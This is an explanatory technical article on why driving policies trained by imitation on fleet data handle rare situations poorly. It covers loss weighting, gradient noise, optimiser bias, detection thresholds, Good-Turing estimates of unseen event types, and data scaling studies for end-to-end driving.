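# The Long-Tail Problem for Driving Policies Learned from Fleet Data

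## How driving systems learn from fleet data, and what the long tail is

A driving policy is the function that turns a car's sensor measurements into actions such as steering, braking and accelerating. Engineers can write this function by hand, but they now fit large parts of it to fleet data, the sensor recordings and driver actions that many vehicles collect in ordinary use. A policy fitted this way tends to do well in common situations, because they appear many thousands of times in the recordings. It does worse in the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up much of the risk on the road.

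### One moment on a freeway

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 65 miles an hour, about 29 metres a second, in the right-hand lane of a freeway. About 150 metres ahead, a row of orange cones starts to slant across the lane, closing it. A van is catching up in the lane to the left, about 40 metres behind. The ego vehicle, as engineers call the vehicle the system controls, will reach the cones in about five seconds.

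A modular system handles this moment in stages. Perception takes the camera images, plus laser and radar returns if the car has those sensors, and outputs a list of objects, such as the cones, van and lane lines, with their positions and speeds. Prediction uses the list to estimate where each moving object will probably be over the next few seconds. Here, the van will most likely hold its lane and speed. Planning combines the object list and the predictions with the map and route to pick a path, such as moving left ahead of the van before the cones close the lane.

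Each stage uses fleet data differently. For perception, people or labelling software mark the objects in recorded images, and a network learns to reproduce the marks. If the cones are left unmarked, the network learns to treat them as background. Prediction needs less labelling by hand because the recording shows where the van went next. A planner can learn from the paths human drivers took. Engineers also write planners as explicit rules, or use rules to check the paths a learned planner proposes.

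An end-to-end model replaces all of this with one trained network that goes from sensor input to a planned path. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberately simple one, which researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, built by further training Gemini Flash, a general-purpose model that handles images and text. Its input is the current views from eight cameras, combined into one 768-by-768-pixel picture, along with the car's own motion over the past three seconds and a routing command (straight, left or right). It outputs the car's path for the next five seconds. In the freeway example, the cones would cover very few of those pixels. The input would not include the van's speed, because the model uses no earlier camera frames.

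Xu and colleagues acknowledge that modular systems are easier to interpret and debug. An engineer can check whether the object list contains the cones, but an end-to-end model may not produce such a list. End-to-end models are attractive because they are easier to train at scale. They need far fewer human labels for the intermediate steps, and every recorded mile already includes the path the car took.

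### Learning by imitation

A training example is one input paired with the output that the model should produce for it. For the freeway moment, the input is what the sensors recorded and the desired output is the path that a human driver took. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the desired one, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all examples:

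L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, N is the number of examples, oᵢ is the recorded observation in example i, aᵢ is what the human driver did, π_θ is the policy and ℓ is the loss on a single example. Training a policy this way, to reproduce the recorded actions of human drivers, is called behaviour cloning. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset paper from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the driverless-car company Motional, states that most end-to-end systems still train primarily by imitating expert paths.

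In an invented example, the human driver has moved 0, 0.3, 1.2, 2.6 and 3.5 metres to the left after one, two, three, four and five seconds, while the model's path stays in the lane and runs into the cones. The loss is the average gap between the two paths, 1.5 metres. A path that makes the same lane change two seconds earlier is safe, but its loss is still 1.3 metres. This sort of loss measures distance from one driver's choice, which is only loosely related to danger.

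Open-loop scoring compares the policy's path with a fixed recording. If the path drifts 30 centimetres towards the cones, the next recorded image still comes from where the human driver was, so the drift has no consequences. Huang and colleagues score planners this way, with the surrounding traffic replaying its recorded movements, and note that the method cannot assess recovery or compounding errors, in which small mistakes carry the car into positions that no human driver recorded. In a closed loop, the policy's actions change what it observes next, so after the same drift the cones appear 30 centimetres closer. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for turning dashcam video into driving simulations, treats whether other road users react as a separate question. A simulator can run in closed loop while the van repeats its recorded movements, even if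 the ego vehicle is now in its way.

### Where the systems drive

An operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which a developer designs a system. Regulators can set its outer limits. In March 2024 California allowed Waymo to drive at up to 65 miles an hour on local roads and highways in parts of Los Angeles and the Bay Area, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. An operator may stay well inside such limits, and Waymo did not start freeway rides until 2025. In November 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) widened the permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The DMV tightened the limits on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars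 from every freeway in California because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

By late 2026 driverless taxis were a commercial service with several thousand cars. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It served 15 markets and had reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, relaying TechCrunch). After the California order, it suspended freeway rides in all five markets that had them but kept operating on surface streets (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Tesla's registrations of autonomous vehicles in Texas rose from 42 in May to more than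 1,500 in November, though a registered car may not be carrying passengers. The company carried passengers only in Texas and Florida (Texas Public Radio, 2026, *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026*). Motional and Amazon's Zoox were also expanding in American cities. In China, Pony AI reported 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and aimed for 3,500 in 20 cities by the end of the year (Pony AI, 2026, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, unaudited quarterly results). It sold driverless rides in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, according to the investor article *Pony AI Aktie* (2026).

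Rare events can happen even inside a system's domain. Roadworks can appear on any permitted street, and a storm can start mid-trip. Ghosh and colleagues write that, even with the domain fixed, each additional hour of fleet driving consists mostly of common situations.

### Four kinds of rare situation

Ghosh and colleagues sort rare cases into four groups. Rare objects include debris and animals on the road. Rare layouts include temporary lane closures and washed-out lane markings. Rare behaviours include a vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road and manoeuvres that are normally illegal but correct in the circumstances. Rare conditions include snow, fog, heavy rain and glare.

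A freeway work zone combines these. Cones, barrels, arrow boards and temporary signs mark a layout that contradicts the car's stored map, which still shows the closed lane as open. Flaggers hold up stop and slow paddles, and officers direct traffic by hand. Rain or low sun can make all of this harder to detect, and freeway speed leaves little time to react. A policy trained on many cones, vans and lane changes may still fail here, because the right action can be one that is wrong nearly everywhere else, such as crossing a double yellow line. Ghosh and colleagues cite a federal count of 898 deaths in American construction and maintenance zones in 2023.

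Ghosh and colleagues also tested planners in 2,201 simulated work zones rebuilt from dashcam video. Each planner received the true positions of all objects, so no failure could come from perception. The best one, a learned planner with a rule-based safety check, scored 57.5 out of 100. Removing all moving traffic raised its score only to 62.2, which suggests that the layout is the main difficulty. The result also depended on the scoring rules, which penalised planners for leaving the lanes the human driver had used. When every mapped lane counted as drivable, the same planner scored 68.8. The researchers leave open whether such scores predict what happens on real roads.

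A rare case can be a combination of familiar conditions. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) gives the example of rain of at least 20 millimetres an hour, a curve with a radius of 100 metres or less, a speed of at least 100 kilometres an hour and a vehicle ahead that brakes hard. If three independent conditions each held in 1% of driving, all three would occur together in one millionth of it. Real conditions are often correlated, for example because rain makes people brake, so multiplying their separate frequencies can make a combination look much rarer than it is.

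Rarity and danger are also different properties. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) classes overtaking a cyclist as risky, even though similar events are already on record, and entering a freeway for the first time as new but not especially risky. It also sorts unusual cases by how hard they are to detect, from faulty pixels to events that unfold over a sequence of images. For their dataset, Huang and colleagues count an unusual object or event only if it changes how the ego vehicle drives, so a sofa in the lane belongs to the long tail but one on the hard shoulder does not.

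### How rare the long tail is

Waymo's dataset of long-tail driving, which other researchers now use as a benchmark, comes with a much-repeated number. Xu and colleagues describe its situations as ones that occur with a frequency of less than 0.03%. That is a share of miles driven. They ran an automatic filter over logs covering 6,391,012 miles, and the filter picked out 6,888 of them, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept 30% of what the filter had found. That leaves about 2,070 miles, or one mile in roughly 3,100. (The exact quotient is 0.032%, so "about 0.03%" is safer than "less than".)

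The 0.03% figure depends heavily on what the filter looks for. Its criteria fall into 11 categories, including construction, cyclists, debris and special vehicles. They range from a roadside fire to merging on a freeway, which many commuters do every day. The review removed false alarms but could not restore anything the filter had missed. The filter also relied largely on automatic labels from Waymo's own software, so objects the software failed to detect could go uncounted. The figure is therefore probably too low by Waymo's own definition. It applies only to the places where Waymo's vehicles drove, and it doesn't measure harm.

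A curated dataset is a poor guide to how often situations occur on the road. Intersections, debris and pedestrians account for the largest share of Waymo's collection. Work zones make up a large share of the Motional data, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to how often work zones appear in the driving logs. But they searched logs that engineers had already filtered, and they don't report the total mileage needed to calculate a rate.

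At one long-tail mile in 3,100, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year covers about four such miles. If the 11 categories were equally common, each would come up once in about 34,000 miles. A scenario class is a nameable kind of situation with many variations, such as a stopped school bus with its arm out. Each class would usually be rarer than a category. A hypothetical fleet that drives two million miles a week would still cover about 650 long-tail miles in that time.

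A learned policy depends on how common a situation is in its training data, which can differ from how common it is on the road. Snow, for example, is common in Denver but almost absent from recordings made only in Phoenix. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) relates corner cases, its term for rare and challenging situations, to the distribution of the training data, and includes driving in an unfamiliar location among them.

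## Calculating how much weight a rare event gets in training

If an engineer sorts the training examples by situation, the average loss in behaviour cloning becomes

L = Σₖ p̂ₖ ℓₖ

where p̂ₖ is the share of training examples that show situation k, and ℓₖ is the policy's average loss on them. A situation that fills one frame in 10 million therefore adds one ten-millionth of its own loss to the total. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, a post on the website of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, give the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen in the road. A system could fail every time it met this scene, and the average loss would barely show it.

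That weight is small, but it isn't necessarily too small. Expected harm also multiplies by probability:

H = Σₖ pₖ hₖ

Here pₖ is how often situation k occurs on the road and hₖ is the average harm when the policy meets it. If the training set matched the road and the loss on each example equalled the harm, L and H would be equal. Training would then weight the fallen motorcyclist exactly as expected harm does. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua object to a system that reliably fails in one kind of scene even if its average record is good, and they propose training against the worst scenario class. Their argument is for a different goal and would hold even if training accounted for expected harm perfectly.

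Implicit discounting means that a rare event gets less weight than its probability times its harm would give it. The size of the discount is the event's share of expected harm divided by its share of the training loss:

Dₖ = (pₖhₖ / H) ÷ (p̂ₖℓₖ / L)

A value of 1 means no discount, and a value of 100 means that the event gets a hundredth of its proper share. When the event is as common in the training set as on the road, pₖ and p̂ₖ cancel, so rarity alone does not produce a discount. The discount then depends on how much harm the event causes per unit of loss, compared with the average.

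In this example with invented numbers, a rare state and a small wobble in the lane each account for half of expected harm, and the loss is the squared distance between the policy's path and the human driver's.

| | Rare state | Small wobble |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 |
| Harm per frame | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Contribution to expected harm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Squared path error | 9 | 0.01 |
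| Contribution to loss | 0.0000009 | 0.001 |
| Share of loss | 0.09% | 99.91% |

The rare state accounts for 50% of the harm but only about 0.09% of the loss, so training underweights it by a factor of roughly 550. The harm figure is the hardest to estimate, but even with large errors in it, the rare state is still heavily underweighted. The factor would be about 100 if the true harm were ten times lower and about 1,000 if it were ten times higher. The form of the loss matters more. With plain distance instead of squared distance, the errors are 3 and 0.1, the rare state's share of the loss falls to 0.003%, and the factor rises to about 17,000.

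### Path error is a poor measure of danger

The discount in the illustration comes entirely from scoring distance instead of harm. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 151 scenes from Waymo's long-tail dataset. Annotators compared each planned path with the human driver's and judged whether the difference introduced a new threat. Poutine, a planner built on a vision-language model, had the lowest average path error over five seconds, 2.44 metres, but introduced a new threat in 65% of scenes. RAP, a more conventional end-to-end planner, had the highest error, 2.62 metres, but introduced one in 51%.

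Many of those threats were mild, because the 32 types include low-quality driving. The rates for collision threats alone were 17% for Poutine and 9% for RAP. Sun and colleagues compared only three planners, whose errors differed by less than 20 centimetres, so the reversed ranking may not generalize. They also found that, within a single planner's output, larger errors went with more threats. Path error is therefore somewhat informative about danger, but a small error in the wrong direction can still cause a collision.

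Part of the problem is that losses on predicted positions usually give distant endpoints a larger learning signal than nearer points, as Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*. They ran a planner called VaVAM in a closed-loop simulator and checked where its planned paths overlapped other road users. The overlap rate was 1.2% at the first planned position, 8.2% at 2.5 seconds and 3.5% at the endpoint. Smoothing the middle of each path while keeping its endpoint raised the driving score from 23.1 to 39.6 but changed the average path error by only 3 centimetres.

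In the same runs, the median distance between the planned path and the human path was 1.2 metres in episodes that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in completed episodes. This is weaker evidence than the smoothing test, since a collision may end an episode before the car has time to drift. Training for longer on path error can also fail to help. In *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving system openpilot, longer imitation training gave the lowest path error among related versions, but 18 more scenes scored zero for an at-fault failure. The effect on the overall score was too small to measure reliably.

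*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and closed-loop driving score. Lower error tended to go with better driving, as expected, but the correlation is far from significant (p = 0.43), and the sample is too small to rule out a real relationship.

These gaps also affect common events, but they give too little weight to rare events when an error of a given size does the most harm in unusual places. A thirty-centimetre error that matters little in an empty lane matters a great deal beside a flagger in a work zone.

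### Events missing from the training set

An event that never appears in the training set has p̂ = 0, so it contributes nothing to the loss, however harmful it is. If N frames were independent, the chance of missing an event of probability p would be (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−Np). A training set of 10 million frames would then have a 37% chance of missing the rare state in the illustration.

Video frames are not independent, so the real chance is much worse. If the recording has ten frames a second and each occurrence of the rare state lasts five seconds, one occurrence fills 50 frames. Ten million frames cover about 278 hours of driving and contain 0.02 occurrences on average, so the chance of having none is 98%. In the other 2% of cases, the event takes up about 50 times its proper share of the data, but all 50 frames show the same motorcyclist on the same road in the same light. A thousand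 times more driving would contain about 20 occurrences. The number of separate events is therefore a better measure of coverage than the number of frames.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, warn that imitation learning may fail in safety-critical situations because there is very little or no data on them. They estimate that at human-level safety, a fatal crash happens on average once every 100 million miles or so. The hypothetical fleet from earlier, which drives two million miles a week, would need 50 weeks to cover that distance.

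### Noise from common examples

If the rare event is in the data and the loss measures harm correctly, the event contributes the right amount to the average gradient. But training estimates that gradient from small batches, and variation among common examples can obscure the event's contribution.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, calculate the weight of rare examples for a deliberately simple network with one hidden layer. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes one example at a time and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. Nine in ten examples are of a single common type that has two equally correct labels, one of which is shown at random each time. Similarly, a driver can sometimes merge safely either left or right. The remaining tenth are many different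 rare examples, each with one fixed label.

The derivation follows the parameter direction that encodes one rare example, which appears with probability p:

1. In T steps the example appears about pT times. Its label never changes, so every appearance pushes the same way and the pushes add up to a signal of about pT.
2. Common examples fill nearly all the other steps. Their random labels push back and forth, and T random pushes leave a net displacement that grows as √T. In a space of d dimensions, a typical push has only about 1/√d of its length along any one direction, so the noise is about √(T/d).
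3. The signal divided by the noise is p√(Td). The network can learn the example reliably only when this ratio is at least about 1, which requires

T ≳ 1 / (d p²)

An example that is ten times rarer thus takes a hundred times as many steps. With d = 1,000 and p = 1 in 10 million, the formula gives 100 billion steps, although the example first appears after about 10 million steps. Larger batches reduce the number of steps but not the total number of examples, because averaging over a batch reduces noise only by using more data.

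The result depends heavily on d. The rare example takes about 1/p training steps to appear once, and the noise bound is larger than that only when p is below 1/d. If d were the number of colour values in a 768-by-768-pixel image, about 1.8 million, the same example would need about 57 million steps, less than six times the number it takes to appear once. The post does not establish what value of d would describe a real driving network.

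The construction also has a gap. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's solution for their network, the hidden units that handle rare examples are switched off for common ones, so common examples do not update them. The noise would therefore stop reaching those units once the network reached that solution. The argument describes an earlier phase of training, whose length the post does not calculate. The post's derivation of slow scaling exponents rests on the same bound, and its suggestion that deeper networks fare worse is a conjecture. The post includes no tests on a driving model. It appears on a company website and ends by pointing readers to Meteor, Mobileye's own tool for finding failures.

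### The curse of rarity

An earlier academic paper, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), makes a similar argument. The "curse of rarity" is the combination of very rare safety-critical events and driving environments with a vast number of variables. As a result, most of the data contain little information about the events that matter. The problem gets harder as vehicles become safer, because they produce fewer critical events to learn from.

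Their theorem concerns the gradient, the vector of slopes that shows how to change each parameter. Let Y be the contribution of one example to one component of the gradient, and let μ be its average. Liu and Feng divide the data into normal events and rare critical events, which have total probability p, and make two assumptions:

- The contributions of normal events average to zero, so the whole of μ comes from critical events.
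- The typical size of Y² is the same in critical events as in the data as a whole.

We can estimate μ in two ways. The first uses every example, and its variance per example is E[Y²] − μ². The second sets the contribution of every normal event to zero. Its average is still μ, but its variance per example is pE[Y²] − μ², which is at most p times the first variance. Keeping the normal events therefore multiplies the variance by at least 1/p, which is at least a million for events that make up one example in a million.

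Liu and Feng describe this growth in variance as exponential in rarity. They define rarity as −log₁₀ p, so each extra unit makes an event ten times less likely and the variance at least ten times larger. In terms of probability, the factor is 1/p.

The theorem and Mobileye's bound are closely related. An estimate becomes useful when the number of examples reaches about σ²/μ², the variance divided by the squared average. If the critical event has probability p and a typical contribution has size g, then μ is about pg. With all the data, the variance is about g², so the estimate requires about 1/p² examples. With only critical events, the variance falls to about pg² and the estimate requires about 1/p examples, roughly the number needed to see the event once. Mobileye's formula has the same p² and an extra factor of d, because it spreads the noise over d directions.

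Both assumptions are hard to satisfy at once when training a driving policy. Early in training, ordinary frames teach the policy to stay in its lane and follow traffic, so their contributions do not average to zero. Later the average may be close to zero, but by then the policy has fitted ordinary driving and its errors on rare events are probably larger than average. If Y² were 100 times larger in critical events, the variance factor would fall from 1/p to about 1/(100p). Liu and Feng acknowledge that they chose the assumptions to simplify the analysis and that neither has to hold strictly. Their worked example also uses a different task, in which simulated background cars are trained to challenge a self-driving car and uneventful driving contains almost no information.

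In their 2022 version, Liu and Feng argue that the critical events used for training should include near misses as well as crashes, because the policy also needs examples in which it avoided a crash. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) quotes Liu as saying that near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing. If a near miss were equivalent to a crash for training, including near misses would cut the 1/p² requirement by a factor of a million. The university reports that training on both improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at its test facility, but does not give the baseline.

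### The optimiser can add its own discount

Learning on rare examples can be slow even without sampling noise. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) removed this noise by computing each update from the full training set. In one test, half the images came from 10 classes with about 5,000 images each, and the other half came from about 10,000 classes with five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes. Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter by the recent size of its gradients, made progress on both the common and the rare classes.

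A toy model in which each class has its own parameter explains the difference. After t steps of gradient descent with step size α, the error on a class of frequency p is (1 − αp)ᵗ of its original value. Learning that class therefore takes on the order of 1/p steps even with no noise, and a larger step size would make the updates for common classes unstable. Two later theoretical papers, *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) and *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025), study similar effects in simplified language models using sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount whatever the size of its gradient. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* finds that this makes progress much more even across common and rare words. Mobileye's bound assumes SGD, so its figures may not carry over to networks trained with Adam.

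Adam can cause a different problem. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026), a preprint, studies the probabilities that language models assign to tokens, the pieces of text they predict. When a rare token appears, its gradient is suddenly large, so Adam scales down the update that raises the token's predicted probability. During the long gap before the token appears again, this scaling weakens, and many small updates lower the probability. The probability can therefore settle below the token's true frequency, and lowering the learning rate does not remove the bias.

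Kar derives the exact size of the effect for a related optimiser, RMSProp, when tokens appear at regular intervals. With one set of common training settings, a token with a frequency of about 1.2 in a million ends up with roughly 3% of its proper probability. The bias was worse for very rare tokens when they arrived at random, and plain SGD showed almost none. Kar tested small language models and simpler frequency models, not driving networks. The result is most relevant to outputs that are also probabilities, such as those for object classes. There, the bias would be a true discount, because more training would not remove it.

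### Shortcuts make common causes rare

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right action in most of the data but isn't the reason that action is right. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a model that decides whether to stop or go by watching neighbouring drivers instead of the actual cause, such as a traffic light.

Training may not correct a model that copies neighbouring cars instead of looking at the traffic light. Suppose, as an invented example, that copying gives the right answer in 999 of every 1,000 frames at traffic lights. The model makes no error in those frames, so only the remaining one trains it to look at the light. Red lights are common, but red lights with misleading neighbours are a thousand times rarer and have all the problems of a rare event. The model would fail when the car reached a red light alone or beside a driver who ran it.

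A model can also take a shortcut by extrapolating the car's recent motion. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that this earns good path-error scores on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. A car that has held its lane at constant speed for three seconds will usually do so for the next five. The simple end-to-end model that Xu and colleagues describe receives this motion history as input. In the earlier freeway example, extrapolation would give nearly perfect paths for miles and then steer the car into the cones.

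Engineers can look for shortcuts by calculating the loss only on frames where the suspected shortcut and the real cause would lead to different actions. A failure on those frames would not be visible in the average loss over all frames at traffic lights.

### Thresholds discard what the model found

Even if training succeeds, the driving software can still ignore a rare event afterwards. A detector gives each possible object a score, and the software usually ignores any object that scores below a threshold. If the score is an accurate probability, it will often be low for a rare object.

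In another invented example, a dark shape lies on the road. Before the system examines the image closely, the odds that the shape is a fallen rider are 1 to 100,000. The image is 1,000 times more likely if the shape is a rider than if it is a shadow, which raises the odds to 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%. If the system only lists objects with a probability of at least 50%, it leaves out the rider, and the planner treats the road as clear.

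Suppose that hitting the rider costs 1,000,000 units of harm and braking for a shadow costs 100, mainly through the risk of a collision from behind. Ignoring the shape then has an expected cost of about 10,000, against 99 for braking. The threshold q at which the two costs are equal is

q = 100 / (100 + 1,000,000)

or about 0.01%. A threshold of 50% would be right only if a missed rider and a false alarm did equal harm.

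Lowering the threshold causes more unnecessary braking. At a probability of 1%, about 99 of every 100 brakings would be unnecessary. Liu and Feng's 2022 version describes the same trade-off, in which any missed critical scenario could be fatal but too many false alarms make a vehicle overcautious. A gentler response, such as slowing slightly while the cameras gather more evidence, makes each false alarm less harmful and so justifies a lower threshold.

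Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, use two models in sequence. The first has a threshold low enough to keep most of the rare critical cases while discarding the easy ordinary ones. The second sorts the smaller, less imbalanced set that remains. They report better results than with standard methods on data with more than 10,000 ordinary cases for each critical one. They tested the method on a simulated lunar lander and a two-legged walking robot, so the results do not show how well it would work with traffic.

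Prediction modules can also apply a threshold. A module that passes on only the six most likely movements of a van gives every other movement a probability of zero, including a sudden swerve that it correctly rated at 1 in 1,000. Planners that sample too few futures also miss the swerve. An engineer can find where the weight was lost by checking the raw scores for known rare events before any cut-off. If the network gave the rider 1% and the swerve 0.1%, it had already identified both possibilities, and changing the cut-off may help more than retraining.

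## Judging whether more driving data would be enough

Before searching recordings or changing how a model trains, an engineer has to decide whether to keep driving until the fleet encounters the rare event. For a known kind of event, the first step is to estimate how many the fleet would encounter. Suppose an event happens once per 10 million miles on average and its occurrences are independent. The expected count in 20 million miles is 2, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−2), or 13.5%, by the same formula as for events missing from a training set. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 30 million miles.

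One recording is rarely enough to train on. If the policy needs 500 varied examples, the fleet has to drive about 5 billion miles. Whether a company can reasonably wait for that data depends on how quickly its fleet accumulates miles. The hypothetical fleet that drives two million miles a week would take 48 years. A million privately owned cars, each driving 12,000 miles a year, would take five months if they saved the right recordings.

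These figures underestimate the mileage needed if several cars record the same event. With ten recordings of each flooded road, collecting 500 different floods takes ten times the mileage.

### Estimating what the fleet has never seen

The calculation above works only for events that somebody has thought of. Good-Turing estimation, a statistical method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates how many future events will be of a type that is missing from the collection:

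share of events of an unseen type ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of events collected so far and n₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once among them. In an invented example, reviewers sort 10,000 unusual events into types and find 400 types with a single event each. The estimate is 400 / 10,000, so about 4% of the next unusual events will be of a new type.

This works because if one event is removed from the collection of 10,000, the other 9,999 lack its type only if it was the sole example, which is true of 400 events. The next event on the road has almost the same chance, about 4%, of being a new type. If the fleet meets an unusual event every 1,000 miles, it will meet a new type about every 25,000 miles. At two million miles a week, that is about 80 new types a week at first.

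The estimate doesn't give the number of unseen types or the harm they would do. It also depends on how finely the reviewers sort events. Splitting "debris" into ladders, sofas and tyres creates more types with only one example, which raises the estimate. Counting ten recordings of one flood as ten events lowers it, because a type that occurred once then appears to have occurred ten times. The method also assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones, which stops being true when the fleet moves to a snowy city.

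### The heavy-tail ceiling

If many types remain unseen, fixing each failure as it appears may achieve very little. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The table shows both worlds after a billion miles of testing, with a Good-Turing estimate for each.

| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
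|---|---|---|
| Miles per occurrence of each type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Types seen | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Next surprises that are of a new type | Almost none | About 99% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every type seen | No surprises left | 1.01 million |

The average distance between surprises is the same in both worlds, but an engineer can use the Good-Turing estimate to tell which one the fleet is in. In the world with 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only ones of their type.

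The two worlds are hypothetical, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide about the real world. He is more definite in a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he argues that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. He adds that retraining on a known case may fail to fix it. He sees the practical question as whether developers can catch enough cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, and he thinks that point is easily a decade away.

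Koopman's arithmetic assumes that each fix removes only one type of surprise. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he accepts that generalizing from recorded events to wider classes will help. If the 100,000 types fell into 1,000 families of 100, and fixing one member fixed its whole family, a billion miles would reveal about 63% of the families. Fixing those would raise the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles instead of 1.01 million, which is much better but still far from solving the problem.

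The unseen share shrinks more slowly when the tail is heavier. In a Zipf distribution, the frequency of the k-th most common type is proportional to k^(−s), and a smaller s means a heavier tail. After N events, the unseen types are mostly those with a frequency below 1/N, and their combined share falls roughly as N^(−(s−1)/s). Cutting the unseen share from 4% to 0.4% therefore takes 100 times as many events if s = 2, and 100,000 times as many if s = 1.25.

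An engineer can check whether s is closer to 2 or 1.25 by calculating n₁/N on increasingly large subsets of the collection. A fall from 12.6% at 1,000 events to 4% at 10,000 would match s = 2, while a fall from 6.3% to 4% over the same range would match s = 1.25.

### Measured scaling laws for driving

An unseen type does harm only if the policy handles it badly. Researchers can measure the effect of data on errors by training the same model on larger and larger datasets. They often fit the results with a scaling law of the form

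error = ε + B·D^(−c)

where D is the amount of data, c is the exponent, B is a constant and ε is a floor that more data alone cannot remove.

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple camera-based model on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving data from the chipmaker Nvidia. They measured how far the end of the model's three-second path lay from where the human driver went. Their fitted scaling law had an exponent of 0.396. Its floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data, was 54% of the highest error. The fitted error at 8,192 hours was 58% of the highest error, so unlimited data would reduce it by only about 7%. They estimate that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5% improvement about 273,000.

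Those estimates may be too low. A curve fitted to the results up to 2,048 hours implied that 4,793 hours of data would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192 hours. The floor also depends partly on the model, since a larger image network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours.

Performance improved more slowly on less common manoeuvres. Lane changes, which made up 3% of the data, had an exponent of 0.348 and a floor of 64%, compared with 0.413 and 55% for lane keeping, which made up 92%. The larger network narrowed the difference by reducing the data needed by 78% for lane changes and 64% for lane keeping. But a manoeuvre that makes up 3% of driving is far too common to belong to the long tail, so these results cannot show how performance would scale for events that happen once in millions of miles.

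Waymo's study used far more data, 447,000 hours recorded with human drivers. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models that use object positions and map data to predict how road users will move. The loss followed a power law plus a constant as the computing budget grew. The study's exponents of 0.63 and 0.44 describe how fast the best model size and the number of training examples grow with that budget, so they are not comparable with 0.396. With ten times the budget, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and needs 2.8 times as many examples. The researchers report separate results for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but not for common and rare situations.

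*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study done with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, used up to 4 million driving demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours. Average path error fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.188, and the fitted curve had no error floor. At that rate, halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

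The three studies reach different results in closed loop. Naumann and colleagues tested two highway scenarios with little traffic. The distance the car drove before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at around one kilometre. Zheng and colleagues found that safety scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Baniodeh and colleagues found that failures kept falling as they scaled up. However, they counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so fewer failures may not mean fewer collisions.

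Zheng and colleagues got the most useful result for rare cases in a separate experiment. They kept the training set at 2 million demonstrations but included more examples of two types of situation that the model handled badly. For one type, joining a highway's main road from a side road, increasing the examples from 643 to 2,569 cut the error by about a quarter. (The paper reports 22.8%, but the errors it lists give 24.6%.) For the other, increasing the examples from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the error by 32.9%.

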